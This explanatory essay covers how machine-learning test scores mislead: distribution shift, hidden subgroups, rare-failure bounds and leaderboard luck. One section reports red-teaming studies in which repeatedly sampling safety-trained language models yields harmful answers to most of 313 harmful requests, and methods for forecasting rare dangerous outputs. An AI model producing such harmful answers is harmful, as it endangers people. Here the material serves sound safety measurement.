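In a shifted test, developers draw the examples from a different distribution. D'Amour and colleagues' medical example was a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies from different random starting values and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was to be expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a statistical test that allowed for the difference in size still gave p = 0.007.

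They also compared the calibration of two copies. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. The two copies' calibration was almost identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could therefore get different risk estimates for the same patients depending on which copy it received.

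A contrastive test changes one part of an input and compares the model's outputs. D'Amour and colleagues ran one on BERT, an early language model, which they trained five times, fine-tuning each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", then did the same for other professions. A model that doesn't associate a profession with either sex should give both pairs the same score. The difference between the scores correlated with the real share of women in each profession, at 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the model. All 100 models had held-out scores between 0.87 and 0.90, and those scores were only weakly related to how much a model relied on gender.

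So the models did not need a strong gender association to do well on the original task, and developers could in principle select against it without losing much performance. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a similar repair in medicine. Vallon, Overman and colleagues used the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. Doctors expect that a more advanced cancer stage never improves a patient's chance of survival if everything else stays the same. A neural network and a model built from decision trees both broke this rule, in different ways. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should push a prediction in only one direction, built the answers into the tree model as constraints, and report that its performance did not suffer. Their initial comparison changed the type of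 model as well as the seed, so it demonstrates underspecification less cleanly than the comparison of fifty ResNets.

Each stress test covers only the behaviour its designers thought of. D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's result on one test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another. They also argue that a result applies to the particular trained model, not to its architecture or training method. A developer who retrains with a new seed would therefore have to run the stress tests again.

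### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether ImageNet scores, the most familiar in the field, would hold on a new test set made in the same way as the old one. To build the new set, ImageNetV2, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the source of most ImageNet pictures, all uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm the labels, as ImageNet's creators had done. They then ran existing models on the new set, including some from before the rise of deep learning.

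| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The models lost between 11 and 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. Sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point either way, too little to explain the drop. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The main exceptions in the table are at the top, where PNASNet and NASNet had been only 0.4 points apart on the original test.

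A straight line summarizes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Because the slope is above 1, each point gained on the original test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues take this as evidence that overfitting from years of reusing the same test images did not cause the drop. If it had, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the original scores by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

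The new images were harder even though the researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the old ones. They measured difficulty by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows the object named in its label. For each class, they estimated how selection frequencies were distributed in ImageNet and picked new images to match. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in this step. About ten workers judged each image, so the measured frequency was a rough estimate of the true one.

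Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. About one in 1,024 fair coins will. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips. Similarly, an ordinary Flickr image with a high measured frequency often got it by chance, because of which workers happened to judge it. An ImageNet image with the same measured frequency is more likely to have a true frequency that high, because ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the doubtful pictures.

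In a simplified model of the process, the true selection frequencies of the new set follow a mixture of two distributions:

n/(n + α + β) × (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (Flickr's distribution)

Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the shape of the Flickr distribution. With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered Flickr images. More workers reduce that share, but no finite number brings it to zero.

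Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The original measurements had put the average selection frequency at 71% for ImageNet and 73% for the replacement set. The new measurements put it at 85.2% and 80.7%, so the replacement images were harder to recognize. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

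Their correction makes the models look more reliable, but it doesn't make the original score a better forecast. Recht and colleagues used the same source, had detailed records of the original procedure and planned to match the original test's difficulty, yet every model still did much worse on their test. A developer has much less control over how difficult users' inputs will be.

### How researchers fit the line

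In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the pattern held beyond rebuilt datasets. They trained many models on one distribution, measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a second one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They used more than 3,000 models in all, from nearest-neighbour programs to large neural networks.

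Since accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, a straight line in percentages must fail near the ends. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies before fitting the line. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The fitted relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

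In the ImageNetV2 table, a probit line drawn through just PNASNet and AlexNet has a slope of about 0.94 and an intercept of about −0.31. It predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%. It predicts about 25% for the much weaker Fisher vectors, which is closer to the actual 24.1% than the 18.8% given by Recht and colleagues' straight line.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

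| Held-out data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt version | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise added | 0.44 |

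Training for longer, adding data from the original source or changing a network's size moved models along the CIFAR-10 line but not off it.

A high R² is compatible with differences between models trained with different random seeds. If a group of models ranges from 35% to 83% on the held-out test, a line can explain nearly all the variation in their accuracy on new data and still be off by a percentage point or two for individual models. If all the models scored 75.9% on the held-out test, those errors would be the only variation left, and a line would explain almost none of it.

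### Why there is a line, and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which the line appears. Each example is a list of d numbers from one of two equally common classes. The classes are centred on μ and −μ, with random noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. If θ has length 1, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where θ·μ measures how well the weights line up with the difference between the classes.

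The new distribution shrinks or stretches that difference by a factor α, moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction Δ and multiplies the noise by γ. The transformed accuracy becomes

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

If nothing in training depended on Δ, θ and Δ are almost perpendicular when d is large, and the last term nearly vanishes. All the classifiers then lie close to one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 95% held-out accuracy gets about 87.5% on the new data, and one with 80% gets about 72%, so both do worse but keep their order.

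Models stop falling on the line when θ·Δ differs a lot between them, which happens if the shift affects a feature that only some of them use. Removing the surgical ink, for example, leaves model A's accuracy unchanged but ruins model B's. If a developer made a series of models that relied more and more on the ink, their held-out scores could rise while their accuracy in use fell. D'Amour and colleagues show a related effect in a theoretical analysis of simple neural networks, where a small shift chosen to hurt one trained network tripled its error but had very little effect on another with the same held-out error.

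In some real datasets, accuracy on new data does not follow a line with accuracy on familiar data. One is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue that models check for the spread of breast cancer. The new data come from a hospital that was not in the training set and that stains and scans tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The range stayed wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Adding artificial variation to the training images narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

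The researchers suspect that some of the variation in accuracy on Camelyon17 comes from similarity between its images, since many come from the same slide or hospital. When they imitated this with CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, the models' accuracies on new data spread out. If the same thing happens with Camelyon17, some of the variation reflects how few independent examples the test contains, and a test across many hospitals might show a clearer trend.

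The random noise added to CIFAR-10 disrupted the linear trend for a different reason, which their theory had predicted. The noise was equally strong in every direction, whereas real images vary more in some directions than in others. When they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Extra training data can also move a model off the line. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others on the wildlife photographs, perhaps because ImageNet includes more camera angles. On the satellite images, pretraining made models more accurate but left them on the same line. Developers who know the line for one family of models can't assume it holds for models with different pretraining.

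### WILDS and the effect of the seed

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including Camelyon17, the satellite images and the wildlife photographs. Standard models did worse on the shifted data in all ten. On Camelyon17, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%. *WILDS* includes only datasets with large drops, so its results are not typical of all shifts. It leaves out others, such as some sets of Amazon and Yelp reviews, in which a change of period or product category lowered accuracy only slightly.

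They also separated the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new data, which had complicated the ImageNetV2 results. One task is to find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. A model trained on European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones, but densely planted wheat is harder for any model, which could explain part of the shortfall. When they replaced some of the European training images with North American ones, the score on the same test rose to 63.3%, so at least 13.7 points of the shortfall came from the mismatch between training and test data.

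Koh and colleagues repeated their training runs and found little sign of the variation that D'Amour and colleagues had reported. Across eight of the datasets, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 points on unshifted data. They excluded two datasets whose shifted scores came from small subgroups, because small samples make scores vary more. They suggest that WILDS may have reduced the variation because its training data came from several hospitals, regions or cameras, which makes it harder for a model to rely on the quirks of one. They also suggest that choosing settings with a shifted validation set may have helped.

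This counts against the claim that underspecification is everywhere, but only weakly. Some of the averages rest on as few as three runs, which give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The average also hides differences between datasets. For the cell images in WILDS, the standard deviation on shifted data was 0.4 points, while for Camelyon17 it was 6.4. Camelyon17 scores also varied by 5.2 points on familiar hospitals, so the seed mattered there with or without a shift.

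Koh and colleagues measured average accuracy under shifts such as a new hospital or a later year, while D'Amour and colleagues often tested a single behaviour, such as reliance on gender. Both results can hold for the same models. The ResNet copies had similar accuracy on ObjectNet, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated images.

### Choosing a model and forecasting its accuracy

In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* reported that Moritz Hardt, whose book argues for a science of benchmarks, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but repairable. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". ImageNet shows how a flawed benchmark can still lead to progress. Models scored more than ten points higher on it than on a nearly identical set of photographs, but researchers who used its scores to pick the better method were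 usually right.

A buyer often needs to know a model's accuracy as well as its rank. Suppose a company wants to sort photographs like those in ImageNetV2 and will lose money unless the program is right at least 80% of the time. PNASNet, the best model available on the original test, scored 82.9% there, so the company would buy it. In use it would be right 72.2% of the time, and the company would lose money even though the original test ranked the models almost perfectly.

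The company could have found this out by labelling 400 of its own photographs. The margin of error around 72% would be about 4.5 points either way, which is small enough to rule out 80%. The same 400 photographs would be almost useless for choosing between PNASNet and a rival that was really 0.4 points better. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the images, the company would need about 25,000 labelled photographs to detect that difference reliably. Large public test sets are useful for such fine comparisons, provided that the models rank in the same order on the company's own photographs.

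A developer with scores for several older models on both held-out and deployment data could instead fit a line and use it to forecast a new model's deployment accuracy from its held-out score. This also requires labels from deployment, and the forecast is reliable only if the new model falls close to the same line. Koh and colleagues found that a validation set from other shifted sources worked at least as well as an ordinary one for choosing between models. They note that earlier experiments on DomainBed, another collection of shifted datasets, had shown the opposite, possibly because DomainBed has fewer sources and they differ more from each other, such as cartoons and photographs, so a model's performance on one is a poorer guide to its performance on the next.

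## Why held-out averages miss rare and costly failures

If a developer tests a model on exactly the mix of inputs that its users will produce, the held-out score is a good estimate of how often the model will be wrong. But it doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes will do, and a failure too rare to occur in the test set has no effect on it.

### Errors with different costs

An error rate counts every mistake equally. To measure harm, replace the 0-or-1 loss with c(f(x), y), the cost of giving the answer f(x) when the correct answer is y. The expected cost of using the model once is

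C(f) = E_P[c(f(X), Y)]

For a program that looks for a disease with prevalence π, the formula becomes

C(f) = π × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

Two hypothetical programs check 10,000 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, and 100 of the X-rays show one. In this example, a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss counts as 100.

| Program | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
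|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 99.0% | 6,040 |
| B | 10 | 290 | 97.0% | 1,290 |

Program A is more accurate but does almost five times as much harm. Program B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than five times as harmful as a false alarm. A program that never flagged anyone would match A's 99.0% accuracy.

In *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng writes that people may forgive a search engine for imperfect results on "apple pie recipe", but if they type "youtube" they expect to find YouTube. An unweighted average counts both failures equally. Ng writes that weighting test examples by importance can solve this in theory but doesn't always work in practice. One difficulty is that developers can only weight failures that occur in the test. If a common error happens in 2% of uses and does 1 unit of harm each time, it adds 0.02 units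 to the expected harm per use. A failure that happens once in a million uses and does 100,000 units of harm adds 0.1 units, five times as much, but a test set of 10,000 examples has only about a 1% chance of containing it.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Some costly failures do occur in the test set, but developers overlook them because nobody has labelled the group of cases in which they happen. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

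The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The drain is a shortcut, like the surgical ink on skin lesions. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. A hospital with the same mix of patients as the test set would see the same overall AUC of 0.87, but the model would do worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

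Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a model that detects hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 that ran through the neck of the thigh bone. At these rates, that last group accounted for about seven of the model's twelve misses but only 13% of the fractures.

Models don't always do badly on small subgroups. In a third dataset of limb X-rays, which doctors had labelled normal or abnormal, metal implants appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model detected them with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43%, but the model detected it with an AUC of only 0.76, probably because its signs are subtle and the original labels often missed it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this weakness matters much to patients, since the disease is rarely urgent. Developers therefore need to know how much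 harm the errors in a subgroup cause, as well as how often they occur.

Stratifying the test by recorded attributes, such as age, sex or hospital, would not have revealed the problem with chest drains, which the original labels did not mention. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures in medical imaging don't always follow the recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that accuracy can also fall because of properties of the image signal that nobody enters in a clinical record.

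### The rule of three

If a failure never occurs in a test, developers can still put an upper limit on how often it happens. Let p be the probability of the failure in each use. The probability that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's bound because it uses the fact that there were no failures. For 10,000 trials without a failure, it gives a limit of 0.03%, compared with Hoeffding's margin of about 1.4 percentage points.

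A failure rate of 0.03% would mean about 3,000 failures if people used the system 10 million times. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 trials can rule out rates above about 0.03%, but can't tell from the test whether the true rate is close to that or zero.

A larger test helps less than one might expect. If a failure happens once in 10 million uses, the chance that it appears in a sample of one million is

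1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the developer would need about 30 million trials.

Like Hoeffding's bound, the rule requires independent trials and a model fixed before the test. If 10,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 questions, the bound may be closer to 3%. If developers correct the failures they find and rerun the test, a second run without failures doesn't count as 10,000 new trials.

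### Test miles for self-driving cars

Under the rule of three, events as rare as fatal crashes require enormous tests. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

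Even a safe fleet would probably fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed for tests in which some failures occur, each at 95% confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
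|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row requires about 96 failures, because the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures. The bottom row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

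Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so developers can measure a crash rate with far less driving than a death rate. But they can't work out the death rate from the crash rate unless they know how severe the crashes will be, and self-driving cars may crash in different ways from human drivers.

A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks, but by then the developer would be running a large service on public roads. If the developer changed the software along the way, the earlier miles would be evidence about an older version. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and suggest adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and limited pilot studies.

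### Rare answers from language models

Language models accumulate uses much faster than cars do. If people send a model a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that safety training makes bad answers rarer and therefore harder to observe in testing.

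A model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. When they took one answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

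An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes would add up over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests at least once. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were usually rarer, but they may still account for some of the increase.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Developers can't test a model on billions of queries before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to use a small sample of queries to forecast how a model will behave on the worst of a large number of them. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a chosen bad behaviour. This is informative even if no answer in the test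 is bad, because it distinguishes a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour from one with a 1 in a billion chance.

They convert each probability to a score, where higher means riskier:

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x))

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

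ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they find the score that one query in n should exceed, by setting S(ψ) to 1/n:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, the exponent will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

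In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used a small set of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 simulated deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

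Across all sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was still below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

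These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but excludes other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The forecast gave advance warning in 75% of the cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some later query did.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but people who want harmful answers may change their queries once they see what works. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a million-fold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

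It can bend much sooner on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they split 2,300 prompts at random into 250 for the test and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The random split rules out distribution shift as the cause.

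Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a forecast can fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the small test set lacks. The line used for the forecast then describes only the ordinary inputs. If a model's scores on those are unrelated to its scores on the rare kind, no method that uses only ordinary inputs can predict the rare scores. They suggest training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with traps.

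In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find rare behaviour by repeatedly selecting the most severe answers in a sample and generating variations on the prompts that caused them. If each step keeps the worst tenth, three steps reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. However, they generated the prompts from random numbers and warn against treating the results as rates in real use. Deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with an unreleased model, uses more realistic prompts but cannot measure failures too rare to occur in the replay.

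### When a test finds a failure, and when it doesn't

A single failure disproves the claim that a model never fails in a certain way, but no number of trials without a failure can prove it. Trials may also find nothing because the test is poor. *Limitations*, from a textbook by the French AI-safety organization CeSIA, gives the example of GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers connected it to suitable software.

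Finding a failure doesn't establish how common it is. If testers see a failure once in 10,000 random trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. If they found it by searching for prompts that cause failures, the discovery gives them no estimate of its rate.

A test without failures limits the failure rate only for the kinds of input it sampled. Testing a pedestrian detector only by day, for example, doesn't show how often it fails at night. If a developer runs 10,000 trials without a failure and the trials are representative of deployment, the developer can rule out more than about 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. But if all the trials were in English and 5% of uses are in French, every French use could fail, so the limit rises to about 500,000.

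## Evaluating in order to tune and rank

Average held-out scores miss rare, serious failures, but developers have a good reason to keep using them. They often want to choose between models, and comparing average scores takes little time or money.

### Better than another model, or good enough to use

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between asking whether a model is better than some alternative and asking whether it is good enough for real use. The answer to the second question depends on the use. The paper compares it to asking whether a glass is good, which means one thing to the parent of a toddler and another to someone serving wine to their boss.

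A single average on a fixed test set suits the first question. Developers can put any two averages in order, which they can't do with two lists of failures. Much of the sampling error also cancels when both models answer the same items, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. If each score has standard deviation σ and the two have correlation ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

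If two models are each right 80% of the time on 1,000 items, each model's score has a standard deviation (σ) of about 1.26 percentage points. The difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points if their mistakes were independent, but under 0.6 points if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.9.

This cancellation doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether a model is good enough. The ranking may carry over to new data even when the scores don't, as with ImageNet.

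### What 200 papers reported

To find out how researchers evaluate models, Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences. Half were about language, with 20 from each annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics from 2017 to 2021. The other half were about computer vision, with 25 from each of three general conferences between 2019 and 2021 and 25 from a medical imaging conference in 2021. The researchers divided the papers among themselves by expertise and recorded each paper's metrics, any statistical analysis and whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data (i.i.d.). All but five papers evaluated a model.

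| What the paper reported | Language (97 papers) | Vision (98 papers) | Total (195 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on i.i.d. test data | 78 | 97 | 175 (90%) |
| Results on other test data | 28 | 25 | 53 (27%) |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 7 | 31 (16%) |
| Error bars | 10 | 16 | 26 (13%) |

At least 33 papers must have used both kinds of test data, since the first two rows add up to more than 195. Most papers didn't indicate how much their scores might vary by chance, even though many called a result "significantly better".

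Hutchinson and colleagues also looked for error analysis, the study of which examples a model got wrong and why. They say that papers typically left it out but give no count, so this evidence is weaker than the figures in the table.

Most of these papers compared a new method with older ones, and i.i.d. test data are a reasonable choice for that comparison. The procedure becomes a problem when a company uses it to decide whether a product is ready. The survey doesn't show how often companies do this. Its newest papers are from 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is evidence of what researchers considered normal then.

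### Luck in the best score

Hardt and Recht describe much of machine-learning practice as trial and error. Developers who work this way try many versions and keep the one with the best score. In the digit example, picking the best of twenty models made the winner's error rate look about 0.3 points too low. This bias grows with more candidates and shrinks with more test items.

Suppose a developer scores 25 models on 1,000 test items, and every model has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 points. The largest of 25 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

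80% + 1.97 × 1.26% ≈ 82.5%

The reported accuracy is therefore about 2.5 points too high. The same calculation for other numbers of models and items gives these average errors:

| Equally good models compared | 1,000 test items | 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

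The developer loses nothing by picking the top-scoring model here, since all the models are equally good. Now suppose the models' true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 1.26 points. The best score among 25 will then be about 3.5 points above the average model's true accuracy. The developer gets a model about 1.8 points better than average and overstates its accuracy by about the same amount.

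Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same items, so their scores differ less by chance. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the 2.5 points become 0.8. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead a company needs over a rival if it has secretly picked the best of 27 related variants. The required lead was the same as if the company had picked the best of 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how similar the 27 were.

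They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before accounting for hidden selection. Neighbours on such a long list are bound to have similar scores, so the result doesn't cast doubt on larger gaps.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck had raised the top scores on 14 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of tasks, ranked all the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess down to match the full number of tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other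 half. Correcting for the estimated luck cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Two of its 173 entries shared the lead at 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues adjusted to 78.3%, attributing the other 0.9 points to luck. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Those seven rises may still have been real, because luck had probably inflated the earlier records too. But 13 entries were too close together for the test to establish which was best.

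### Reusing a test set

Developers can do more damage to a test set if they use each score to decide what to try next. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will probably score about 54%. The scores also reveal a little about the correct answers. If the person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 100 sets, the combined answers will score about 60%. The same combination would still be right only half the time on new questions.

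*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examines how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. It covers 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Teams see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. If they have overfitted to the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones.

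The two scores nearly always agreed. Of 34 competitions scored by accuracy, only one had an overall trend far from equality, and its organizers confirmed that the split was not properly random. In the four competitions with the most submissions, the trend for the top tenth of entries was off by at most about one point, and in one of those four the private scores were higher. Most of the other exceptions had very small test sets, including one with only 90 public examples. Another had about 4,000 examples, but from just seven people.

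A more sensitive statistical test found more small gaps than chance alone would produce, so Roelofs and colleagues don't rule out mild overfitting. They suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum and conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reusing test sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports a similarly mild result for automated searches for the best model settings. About 60% of the searches showed no sign of overtuning, in which settings that look better on the validation set do worse on new data.

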